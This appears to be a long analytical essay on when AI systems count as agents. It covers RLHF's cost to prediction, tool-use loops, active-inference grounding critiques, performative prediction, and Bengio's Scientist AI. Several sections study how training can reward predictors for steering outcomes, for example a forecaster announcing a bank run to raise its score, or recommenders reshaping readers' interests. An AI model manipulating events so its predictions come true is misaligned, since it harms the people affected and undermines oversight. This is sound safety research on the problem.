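Suppose a question has three possible replies, A, B and C, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 under the old model. Raters like only C, so C scores 1 and A and B score 0. With $\beta = 0.25$, the probability of C rises to 0.86, and A and B fall to 0.09 and 0.05.

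If the old model's probabilities matched how often people write each reply, its average surprise on human replies was 0.90 nats, and the new model's is 2.35. The true frequencies give the lowest possible average surprise, so any change that favours better replies over common ones makes the forecast worse, even when training works as intended.

A chatbot meets the first three conditions. Its reply affects what the user writes next, the user's message becomes its next input, and training selected its replies for their effect on raters. However, raters often judge one reply at a time, so training favors replies that people approve of, which may not lead to a good result ten messages later.

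### What preference training does to prediction

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measures how much worse language models predict text after RLHF. It compares base models from two families, Llama 2 and OLMo, with their RLHF-adapted versions, using perplexity, the exponential of the average surprise per token. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing among ten equally likely tokens.

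The nine test collections included Wikipedia, web pages, recent news stories and scientific papers, and conversations with chat assistants. The RLHF versions consistently did worse than the base models, even on the conversations, which resemble the text that RLHF trains models to write. This may be because, as in the example with three replies, people's actual replies vary more than the replies that raters reward. A model that concentrates its probability on the rewarded replies will assign too little to the rest.

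Li and colleagues then tested whether the chat models retained a latent ability to predict text. They gave both the base and chat models further next-word training on text from the same collections, and the base models still predicted better. They also had the models predict the last word of story passages and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one, a measure that depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their size. For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, the average was 7.6 for the base model and 10.0 for the chat version. With 70 billion parameters, the averages were 6.2 and 8.6.

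Overconfidence therefore doesn't fully explain the loss. But the network hasn't necessarily forgotten what it knew, because a reward can also change the order of the options, as it did when C moved from last place to first in the example. The further training is better evidence of a lasting change, although Li and colleagues claim only that recovering the lost ability isn't trivial. The RLHF versions also started that training further behind, so longer training might have closed the gap.

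Li and colleagues' explanation is that the adapted models follow an implicit blueprint. For each of 80 prompts, they collected 100 replies from a base model and 100 from an RLHF version, and adjusted the sampling so that both sets had about the same variety of short word sequences. In the RLHF sets, the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared in 60% of the replies on average. When asked about the differences between Python and JavaScript, the larger RLHF model repeated several long passages, which they call anchor spans, in the same order across replies, with varying text in between. The base model's replies in their examples had no such shared structure.

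When continuing their own text, the adapted models also gave the most probable next token an average probability of almost 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for base models continuing theirs. On text written by people, the RLHF models' predictions were slightly less certain than those of the base models.

Li and colleagues argue that a system acting over a long period needs this kind of predictability, since its plans depend on what it will do later. For example, if each token has a 0.1% chance of sending a reply off course, a 1,000-token reply stays on course only 37% of the time. If the chance is 0.01%, it stays on course 90% of the time. A forecaster of human text can't reduce its uncertainty in this way, because the text itself is uncertain. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that some trade-off between predicting and acting is unavoidable for a network of fixed capacity.

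They also trained linear models to predict future tokens from the network's internal activity. This worked better for an RLHF model than for a base model, each on its own text. They describe this as the RLHF model thinking ahead, which goes too far, because text full of standard phrases is easier to predict several words ahead whether or not anything in the network compares alternatives.

A trade-off is unavoidable if a model must use the same probability distribution for prediction and action, because one distribution can't both match how people reply and favour the best reply, unless people already reply in the best way. But a network can produce different distributions for different prompts, such as "continue this document" and "answer this question". The experiments can't show whether one network can do both jobs well, which depends on its capacity and training. Li and colleagues acknowledge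 that they studied only one method of adaptation and a limited range of models, and didn't repeat the training from different random starting points.

An agent also doesn't need to predict everything. A programming assistant that has become worse at predicting Wikipedia may still predict exactly what a command will do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) measures something closer to what an agent needs. It tests how strongly a model favors the true result of an action over a mismatched one at 710 decision points from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Separately, it samples 64 responses at each point to see which actions the model would choose. An agent can predict an action's result correctly and still choose badly, as the maze-playing model did when it reported a wall and then walked into it, so the two abilities have to be measured separately.

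Li and colleagues propose combining an agent model with a separate predictive model. *Social World Models* (2025) describes a small system of this kind for social situations. One language model suggests an action, another predicts how other people and the surroundings would respond, and the first model revises the action before taking it. The system comes close to meeting the fourth condition because it predicts an effect before it acts. But it predicts only one step ahead and simulates only the first suggested action, so it doesn't compare the predicted results of two actions.

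### Training on outcomes and using tools

A program can sometimes check a result directly, for instance by running tests on code or comparing the answer to a sum with the correct one. Developers can then reward the result itself instead of a rater's opinion. A basic form of this training is close to next-word training. The two updates to the weights are

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{predict}} \propto \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(x), \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{outcome}} \propto (R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y)$$

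Here $x$ is text that people wrote, $y$ is the model's own attempt, $R$ is the attempt's reward and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward of several attempts at the same problem. The first update raises the probability of every document $x$. The second raises the probability of $y$ if its reward is above the baseline and lowers it if the reward is below.

Suppose a model writes ten programs for one task, and two pass the tests. With a reward of 1 for passing, the baseline is 0.2. Each success has a weight of 0.8 and becomes more probable, while each failure has a weight of −0.2 and becomes less probable. If all ten programs fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. This illustrates Byrnes's point that, in learning to act, a failure doesn't show what would have worked.

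Training on outcomes also changes the loop in the context window. A model typically writes out its reasoning before its answer, and the reward for the answer affects the probability of every token before it. Training therefore selects reasoning tokens for their effect on later tokens. Tschantz's loop then also meets the third condition for the network alone, even without tools or a user.

Tools extend the loop to the rest of the world. The model writes a command in an agreed format, and software carries it out and adds the result to the context window as text. A programming agent might run the tests, read an error message, edit a file and run the tests again. The edit changes the state of the computer, and the next error message depends on the edit and the rest of the code. This is the loop between world and system described at the start, with commands as actions and error messages as observations.

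Tool results matter because they don't come from the model. A directory listing is evidence that a file exists, but the model's own statement that the file exists is not, for the reasons that lead to self-delusion.

| Stage | Source of training text | What training rewards | What returns as input | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word training | People | Accurate prediction | Nothing the model wrote | None |
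| Sampling from a base model | No further training | Nothing further | The model's own tokens | First two, for the network alone |
| Chat after RLHF | The model's own replies | Approval | Its own tokens and the user's messages | First three |
| Training on outcomes | The model's own attempts | Checked results | Its own tokens and any tool results | First three, for the network alone |
| Tool use after such training | Usually none during use | Nothing further during use | Results of its commands | First three, in the wider world |

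The table leaves out the fourth condition because none of these stages guarantees it. A model may write down three approaches and choose one, or it may have learned a good rule and follow it without comparing alternatives. Telling these cases apart requires tests of the model's text and its internal activity.

The weights of a language-model agent normally stay fixed during use. The agent can respond to an error message within a task, but when the task ends and the software clears the context window, it loses what it learned unless something has stored it. Kenton and colleagues would hesitate to call the trained network alone an agent, as they would with other frozen policies.

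### The argument that passive models lack grounding

Critics from active inference have said for some years that language models lack something more basic than tools. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) accept that brains and generative AI both use generative models. But an organism's model has to predict and control what the organism will sense when it acts, so each action also tests the model. They think this contact with the world is essential for genuine understanding. The paper's highlights, reproduced in MindBlog's *Comparing how generative AI and living organisms generate meaning* (2024), add that interaction gives organisms "a sense of mattering" on which they build later knowledge.

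The philosopher Andy Clark, one of the paper's five authors, gives an example in *What Generative AI Reveals About the Human Mind* (2024). He often sees his cat and his furniture together, though neither causes the other, but if he treads on the cat's tail, it wails and may scratch him. A creature that acts can learn from such events to tell correlation from cause. Clark grants that text gives language models a real view of the world, because words describe patterns of every kind. But they learn about action from a "verbal fossil trail". They are like someone who has a library of every past experiment but can't run a new one.

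Some evidence counts against the claim that a system needs to act in order to learn about causes, at least in its strong form. The agent that Lampinen and colleagues trained on an expert's experiments learned to run its own experiments, and V-JEPA 2-AC could handle cups without having learned from its own movements. In both cases the records showed actions together with their consequences, which seems to matter most for learning about causes, whoever performs the actions. Clark has a stronger case when he says that acting lets a system test its model, since a record doesn't contain the results of tests that nobody ran.

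*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that a language model inherits the structure that human experience has given to text but cannot ground words itself. It discusses five types of grounding that Mollo and Millière distinguished in 2025: sensorimotor, communicative, epistemic, relational and referential. Language models might achieve the first four through training and use, but referential grounding, the capacity to pick out particular things in the world, is harder. For example, a base model that has read about kettles cannot pick out the one in somebody's kitchen. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) takes the position in its title, which would allow for an intelligent system that interacts with the world through software instead of a body.

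### Passivity as a matter of degree

Kulveit and colleagues replied to Pezzulo's group in 2023 that language models were never wholly passive. People publish text the models write on the web, carry out the models' plans and pick up ideas from them, and other software takes the models' output as input. In Markov blanket terms, the outputs are active states. Kulveit and colleagues also separate two meanings of embodiment, having a tangible body and being physically situated, and say that language models are embodied in the second sense.

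These examples alone would establish only the first condition, which a weather forecast also meets. Kulveit and colleagues see this and locate the main difference in the return path. In 2023 a new generation of a language model appeared about once a year, and little of what earlier models had done fed into its training. They expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons, in one of three ways:

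1. The model's text ends up on the web and in the training data of the next model.
2. Developers use conversations with the model to train later versions of it.
3. The model learns continuously from its outputs and users' responses.

The loop gets tighter down the list. Kulveit and colleagues call a loop tighter when it takes less time, successive models share more of their weights, and interactions make up more of the training data. They also predicted that a tighter loop would make models more likely to change the world to fit their predictions, which raises the separate problem of self-fulfilling predictions.

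Two of their comparisons help explain what a fast loop would add. They compare learning from web text to overhearing conversations that switch every few minutes to another year, place and set of speakers. When someone draws a sword, the listener can't tell whether this is history, fantasy or a video game. We should expect a system trained to predict text with so little context to produce plausible falsehoods. They also describe a person who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to find out where she is. Knowing her hair colour would help, but she could also wave a hand and see which picture changes. A language-model agent can do something similar by creating a file and then looking for it.

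### How the claims of 2023 have aged

Clark's statement that AIs have "no practical abilities to intervene on the world" is out of date. Agents built on language models now write and run programs, operate other software and read the results before taking the next step. This lets them experiment, though mostly on computers. Clark also wrote that more powerful systems that launched responses and adjusted to the effects would begin to get something closer to our grip on the world, and that advertising algorithms already did this to a small extent.

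The gap in the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues described has closed within tasks, where an agent receives the result of each command before it writes the next. It has partly closed in training, because reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts. The loop from deployment back to the weights is still slower and less direct than an animal's. Kulveit and colleagues correctly identified where the loop was missing, but it closed fastest through the context window, which they treated as a minimal version of the loop, rather than through continuous learning.

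Pezzulo's group has also changed its emphasis, but *Shared worlds, shared minds* (Pezzulo, Parr and Friston, 2025) still describes training as passive, because the models have no goals of their own and can't choose what to read or direct their learning. This is now only partly true of training on outcomes, where the model's attempts determine which examples it learns from, but people choose the tasks and define success.

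Pezzulo and colleagues set out three routes to AI systems with bodies. The first is to keep scaling up training on data that people have selected. In the second, a system learns by interacting with its surroundings, and in the third it does so together with people. They concede that the first route may make agency unnecessary for learning if the datasets are large and varied enough. But they suspect that human data would limit the system to what people know and express. Training on outcomes can already take a system past that limit without a body, wherever a program can check the answer. Pezzulo and colleagues also give an example of interactive learning without a body, a digital sports coach that learns which advice improves an athlete's performance.

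They also warn that people have fewer opportunities to oversee a system that learns through its own interactions, and that it may develop strategies nobody understands. This is one reason they favour the third route, in which a system would learn shared norms alongside everything else.

*Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) defines passive training more exactly, as training on data that someone other than the learner has selected. An interactive stage can follow, but it is typically much shorter. Most current systems for robots also start with language and build the rest on it, whereas children learn to handle cups before they learn the word "fragile". The paper concedes that it is unclear whether the mainly passive approach will run into fundamental limits, and that active and passive learning may even arrive at similar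 representations of some domains, such as space. This position is much weaker than the 2024 claim that intervening in the world is essential.

Some of the biology in the paper makes the contrast less sharp. Researchers recorded 109 neurons in a small worm, *C. elegans*, while holding it in place. Its neural activity still moved through distinct patterns that matched going forward, reversing and turning. The grid cells that help mammals navigate also show some of their organisation before the animal has explored anything. Pezzulo and colleagues take such cases to show that the brain starts with its own dynamics and then aligns them with the world through action. But this also means that much of an animal's model comes from evolution rather than from the animal's own interactions. Next-word training gives a language model a starting point in a somewhat similar way, although it selects for accurate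 prediction rather than survival.

The criticism has held up best for physical tasks. *Embodied GPT-5.1* (2026) describes multimodal language models, which also process images, as very good at reasoning about meaning and breaking up tasks. However, they often overlook physical constraints and adapt weakly to feedback from their surroundings. Passive training is one possible cause. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) treats closed-loop use as a separate capability from modelling the world, and points out that a weather emulator can be a good world model without containing a planner. Acting well also requires exploration, a suitable reward and search, so a robot can fail even if its predictions are accurate.

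### Needs, bodies and something at stake

Clark thought that language models would still lack some things after the action loop closed. Many of the brain's predictions are about the body. For example, people feel thirst early enough to drink before they are in danger. These predictions matter to people in a way that next-word predictions don't matter to a language model. Pezzulo and colleagues made the same point in 2026, writing that organisms have needs and goals from the outset, while developers add goals to AI systems later.

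*The Problem of Meaning* (2022) suggests that active inference could supply what is missing, since having to minimise expected free energy could give an artificial agent its own standard for what is good or bad. The paper also notes that such an agent might only be a model of autonomy, just as a model of intelligence may not be intelligent, and that autonomy may require a material body. A designer also chooses the preferences in expected free energy, as the example of the prize and the cue showed, so it is hard to see why they would belong to the agent any more than a reward does.

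Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, try to specify what a body adds to an agent. They define an agent as embodied to the extent that its sensors, its policy and its means of acting are part of the environment, so that events there can change them. By this definition, even simulated reinforcement learning agents are embodied to a small degree, because rewards from the environment change their policies. An agent is mortal if it can enter a state in which it can never act again and no outside reset will restore it. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that an embodied, mortal agent would have to learn how its own body, other agents and the world affect one another, and that it could come to protect others because its own future depends on them. This is still a proposal, which they outline how to study with reinforcement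 learning.

A language-model agent with access to a computer is a mixed case. The text it reads changes how it behaves, and a careless command could delete the files it needs or the program that runs it. But its weights are usually stored elsewhere, and an operator can restart it from a copy, so it isn't mortal in this sense. Nothing in its ordinary training requires it to keep itself running, either. Both facts may matter for whether it understands or cares about anything, but they don't determine whether it acts, since a thermostat meets the first three conditions with nothing at stake.

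## Predictions that change what they predict

A model trained only to predict can still affect the world if people act on its predictions. Suppose a bank estimates each loan applicant's risk of default and charges riskier applicants more interest. The higher payments then make those applicants more likely to default. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes this case and calls such predictions performative. Acting on a prediction can also make it false. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a forecast that a disease will spread, which can lead to public health measures that stop it.

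Both models meet the first condition for acting because their outputs have effects. They meet the second when their developers retrain them on the defaults or infections that followed their predictions. Whether they meet the third, selection for effects, depends on easily overlooked details of their training.

### Stable and optimal models

The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $D(\theta)$, the distribution of the data once people have acted on the predictions of a model with parameters $\theta$. This is an interventional distribution, since it describes what follows from putting that model into use. The model's average loss on the data it helps to produce is its performative risk:

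$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a data point and $\ell$ is the loss. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the data. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data the first one produces, so retraining on those data changes nothing. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce.

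Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic applies to loans. Half of the applicants have missed a payment before and half haven't. The model predicts a default rate of $0.5 + \theta$ for the first group and $0.5 - \theta$ for the second. The true rates would be 0.7 and 0.3 if the model had no influence, but the interest rates change them to $0.7 + 0.25\,\theta$ and $0.3 - 0.25\,\theta$. The table shows the first group. The second group has the same error by symmetry.

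| Model | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, $\theta = 0$ | 50% | 70% | 0.250 |
| Retrained once | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| Retrained twice | 75% | 76.25% | 0.181 |
| Stable, $\theta = 0.267$ | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Optimal, $\theta = 0.4$ | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The stable model predicts the default rate exactly. The optimal model overstates it by ten percentage points but has lower error, because it pushes default rates further from 50%, which makes each borrower's outcome easier to predict. Some borrowers who would have repaid their loans under the stable model default under the optimal one.

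Each round of retraining in this example removes three quarters of the remaining distance to the stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by a given amount, $\beta$ limits how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and $\gamma$ is the least curvature of the loss. Each round multiplies the distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. For the loans, $\varepsilon$ is 0.25 and both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are 2, so the factor is one quarter.

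Retraining can go on forever if a model's predictions change the data too much. Suppose a city closes its schools whenever a model gives an outbreak a probability of 50% or more, and the closures always prevent it. If the probability is lower, the city does nothing and the outbreak happens. A model retrained on the latest outcome alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100%, and it is wrong every time. No forecast is stable. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 50%, which closes the schools and prevents the outbreak.

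The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if the loss lacks the required curvature or smoothness, or if the data are too sensitive to the model. The loss of a neural network generally lacks that curvature, so the guarantee does not cover most systems that people now use for prediction.

### When training rewards steering

The gradient of the performative risk shows where a reward for changing the world can enter. If $p_\theta(z)$ is the probability of a data point under $D(\theta)$, then

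$$\nabla PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[\nabla_\theta\, \ell(z;\theta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\,\nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(z)\big]$$

The first term improves the predictions on the data as they are. The second rewards the model for making low-loss data more common, much as training on outcomes makes successful attempts more common. For the stable loan model, the first term is zero and the second is −0.133, so the bank could still reduce the error by slightly overstating the risk.

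On a fixed dataset, such as the documents used for next-word training, $p_\theta(z)$ does not depend on $\theta$, so the second term vanishes and training does not reward the model for changing the world. Ordinary retraining also omits this term, because each round treats the data as fixed even though earlier models influenced it. This is why the bank ends up at the stable model rather than the optimal one.

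So data influenced by a model's predictions are not enough to reward steering. There must also be a process that compares models by how well they did after their predictions took effect. If the bank tried the stable model in one town and the optimal model in another, and kept whichever had the lower error, it would keep the optimal model, which caused more defaults among people who had missed a payment, even if nobody at the bank intended this.

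Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, and hidden if the learner still would not learn that behaviour even with plenty of training. They were concerned that changing the training method could reveal a hidden incentive.

In the simplest test by Krueger and colleagues, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero. The best prediction at any one step is zero for both. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step, which makes it easy to predict. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now to get a smaller one later. The researchers count this as a failure because the task was to predict the numbers, not to control them.

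Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. The experiment then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often failed. The loss was the same as before, but the copying favoured learners that had made their own later data easier to predict.

A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point at once but loses a full point in the next round. The agent's training counted only the immediate reward, so it should always have defected. Ordinary training passed again, and population-based training with large populations again often failed. Q-learning failed in three of five runs, without any copying between learners. The agent seldom changed its move,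 so when it cooperated, it had usually cooperated in the previous round too, which made the reward higher. Q-learning then credited the present move with the reward produced by the previous one.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic, and readers came back more or less often depending on whether the top article suited them. Population-based training reached high accuracy sooner than ordinary training, and it changed both the readership and its interests faster. At the same accuracy, it also produced more change, but only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time.

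Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner benefits from any change it makes. This reduced failures in the first two tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, but it did not work for the news service. Because the simulation guaranteed that recommendations would change readers, we can't use it to estimate how much real recommenders do so. It does show that we can't determine from the loss function alone whether training has selected a predictor for its effects.

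### Scoring a forecast that affects the event

A forecaster who knows how people will react to a forecast has the same incentive, even when learners don't copy one another. Economists and statisticians reward forecasters using scoring rules, which assign points based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected score. The logarithmic score, the negative of surprise, is proper. But most of the theory assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

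Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is $p$, the actual probability of a run becomes

$$f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9)$$

They call a forecast honest if it is still true after publication, so that $f(p) = p$. The honest forecasts here are 10%, 60% and 90%. The quadratic score, another proper rule, is twice the probability assigned to the actual outcome, minus the sum of the squared probabilities of all outcomes.

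| Published forecast | Actual probability of a run | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

A forecaster gets the highest score by announcing that a run is certain, although that forecast slightly overstates the probability and very likely ruins the bank. Even among honest forecasts, the rule gives higher scores to extreme ones, and it gives the same score to one that leaves the bank fairly safe and one that probably destroys it.

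Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule fails in some situation, even when there is only one honest forecast. If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a rule can be designed to keep the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as desired. But under such a rule, an error near 67% might cost a human expert millions of dollars and the same error near 50% only a few cents. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. The problem isn't confined to contrived examples: in 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) does identify a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model with two outcomes and audits.

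A more general remedy is to change how the forecaster improves its forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest holding the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast, then updating the probabilities and repeating. This is another form of the bank's retraining procedure, and the forecasts it settles on are honest. But the result can depend on the starting point. A forecaster that starts at 50% for the bank run moves down to 10%, and one that starts at 70% moves up to 90%. The first probably saves the bank and the second probably ruins it, although neither has any incentive to cause a run.

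### Answers that nobody reads

Another way to remove the incentive is to reward a predictor only when its answer could not have affected anyone. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) calls such a system a counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from people and sends it to an automatic checker, which later compares it with what happened. Only these hidden answers earn a reward. If $R$ is the reward for accuracy and $I_E$ is 1 when the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, the oracle receives

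$$R' = I_E\,R$$

The oracle's best policy is to give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a diagram in which no arrow runs from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing that world.

The design assumes that a machine can check the answer, that the answer can't affect whether it stays hidden, and that hiding it has no effect of its own. If the newspaper publishes a forecast every week, readers may take a missing one as a bad sign, and the oracle would then be predicting their alarm. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which answers go missing only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so nobody has to withhold a real one.

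People who want a warning often want to know what would happen if the warning were never given. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* notes that someone who asks about future risks wants a self-defeating prophecy, one that leads people to prevent what it predicts. For example, "The dam will fail next spring if nobody acts" is still a good answer after engineers have repaired the dam.

For other questions, the answer can be accurate for the case where nobody reads it but wrong once people do. Suppose the probability of a bank run is 30% if nobody reads a forecast. The oracle answers 30%, people read it, and the actual probability becomes 24.6%. The error is small here, but the design does not limit its size or stop users from acting on the answer. Krueger and colleagues make the related point that removing an incentive for a behaviour does not prohibit the behaviour, which can still occur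 by accident. The oracle likewise has no incentive either to choose or to avoid an answer that causes a panic.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio has built a research programme around predictors of this kind. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. They foresee it helping human scientists, checking the actions that AI agents propose, and helping to design more capable AI safely.

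In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the available ways to affect the world. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two. LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025, is worried about present systems. It argues in *The Case for Scientist AI* that training an assistant to please people amounts to training it to "care" about the effects of its outputs.

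In 2025, Bengio and colleagues planned to deal with self-fulfilling predictions much as the counterfactual oracle does. The system could answer as if it did not exist or had no effect on the rest of the world. This assumption becomes harder to apply as people rely on the system more. If a hospital already plans its staffing around the system's forecasts, it is unclear what "next month's staffing if the system had no effect" means.

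The main advance of 2026 replaces that premise. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, treat a published answer as an intervention, citing Ortega and colleagues, so publishing a forecast can change the predictor's beliefs about the future but not about the past. If $Q$ is the predictor and $\tilde Q$ the published answer, then an answer $q$ to the question $y$ in context $x$ should satisfy

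$$q = Q\big(y \mid x,\ do(\tilde Q = q)\big)$$

This is the requirement that Oesterheld and colleagues call honesty, and for the bank run it again allows 10%, 60% and 90%.

The training uses two further ideas. The first is to have a separate process label most text, before training, as a claim by someone, such as "the bank's director said that deposits are safe", and present only measurements, computations and proofs as plain statements of fact. The predictor then treats the safety of the deposits as one possible explanation of the director's statement, and has to estimate whether they are in fact safe. Bengio and colleagues hope that this will stop the predictor from imitating human goals along with human text. For the same reason, they would not start from an existing language model.

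The other idea is consequence-invariant training, in which the loss, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the model must not depend on what happens after deployment. This is stricter than using a fixed dataset because it also forbids the kind of selection that made Krueger's learners fail. Bengio and colleagues explicitly rule out choosing a version based on its errors after deployment.

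They then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose answers would lead to serious harm despite a safety filter:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\,R_{\text{shell}}$$

All possible predictors can be grouped into bands with roughly equal training loss. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can increase that share. If one predictor in a million is dangerous and training makes such predictors at most a hundred times more common, the probability of getting a dangerous one is at most one in ten thousand.

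Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is tiny because the harms they consider require either many false reassurances that fit together or very large errors. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be modest because consequence-invariant training never rewards such a pattern. Both arguments are reasonable, but the bound is informative only if both numbers are small, and the one-in-a-million figure above is only an illustration. Training could still favour dangerous predictors by accident if whatever makes them dangerous also makes them easy for the optimiser to find.

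The paper lists requirements for the process that separates claims from facts but gives no complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and mentions experiments to test them. It also says that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

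### Who chooses the answer

When several honest answers exist, Bengio and colleagues assign the choice to separate, inspectable code that follows explicit criteria such as safety. It withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the probability of harm too far above what it would be with no answer. For the bank run, the code would presumably publish 10%.

That is a good outcome for the bank, but the code chose this output by comparing the predicted consequences of several. The predictor and the code together meet the fourth condition, though the predictor alone doesn't. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may be an agent even if the predictor isn't, but they claim it has the advantage that its criteria are written down where people can check them. An operator who had bet against the bank could write different criteria and publish 90% just as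 honestly.

*AI Safety* (2026) gives a more practical example. An AI agent, which supplies the goal, proposes to install a software patch. The predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer of software allows the installation only if the forecasts stay within preset safety limits.

Someone could easily give the predictor a more active role. It can already serve as a transition model, so they could use it to predict the outcomes of a thousand possible actions, score those outcomes by profit and carry out the most profitable action. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the proposal fails to think through the consequences of success, and this use of the predictor looks like one of those consequences. LawZero says it is now researching agentic extensions.

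Predictions can also affect training data over longer periods. Bengio and colleagues allow later training runs to include what happened after earlier answers, as ordinary observations. Each run treats its dataset as fixed, as the bank does when it retrains on new defaults, so the training itself doesn't reward steering outcomes. But the people in charge decide which predictors to keep funding and which to replace. If they keep the ones whose forecasts came true most often, they are selecting predictors partly for their effects on outcomes, even if all the training code is consequence-invariant.

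## How to tell whether a system plans

Bengio and colleagues' complete system contains code that compares possible answers, so anyone who reads the code can see that it plans. A trained neural network has no such code, and an observer often has only a record of its inputs and outputs. Jeff Beck argued in a January 2026 interview with Machine Learning Street Talk that such a record can never show whether a system plans.

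### A planner and a lookup table

Beck thinks that people who call something an agent usually have in mind how it computes its policy, for example by planning, because even a rock has a policy. But if a program simulates the consequences of many possible actions, picks the best plan and carries it out, someone who can't see the simulations sees only a sophisticated function from inputs to actions. The published overview of the interview contrasts such a program with a lookup table, which stores an answer for every possible input. If the table gives the same answers as the planner, no one can distinguish the two by testing inputs and outputs.

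An incomplete substitute is easier to detect. The interviewer, Tim Scarfe, imagines keeping only a record of the path an agent actually took. The recorded moves of a chess game, for example, stop making sense as soon as the opponent plays a different move.

Beck offers two ways to tell whether a system plans. One is to inspect its internal workings, as the author of a chess program can do to see whether it searches ahead. The other is to compare descriptions of its behaviour. If describing the behaviour as a plain function takes a huge number of parameters, but describing it as a tree search takes only 40 or so, Beck would adopt the tree search description and call the system an agent. He stresses that this comparison shows only that the system behaves as if it were planning.

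In the heated room, simplicity can count against describing the controller as a lookup table without showing that the controller plans. Suppose it bases each decision on the past day's hourly readings from an unreliable thermometer that shows "warm" or "cold". A table of its behaviour needs $2^{24}$ rows, or about 16.8 million. A planner needs only four probabilities for the room, two for the thermometer, a value for warmth, a penalty for heating and a short search procedure. But a rule that keeps a running probability that the room is warm, and heats whenever that probability drops below a fixed threshold, is also short, and it never simulates a future.

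Beck would prefer to measure agency by degree rather than draw a sharp line between agents and objects. He suggests something like transfer entropy, which measures how much past inputs help predict a system's outputs beyond what its past outputs reveal. He concedes that this would measure how sophisticated a policy is, not whether planning produced it.

### Changing what the outputs do

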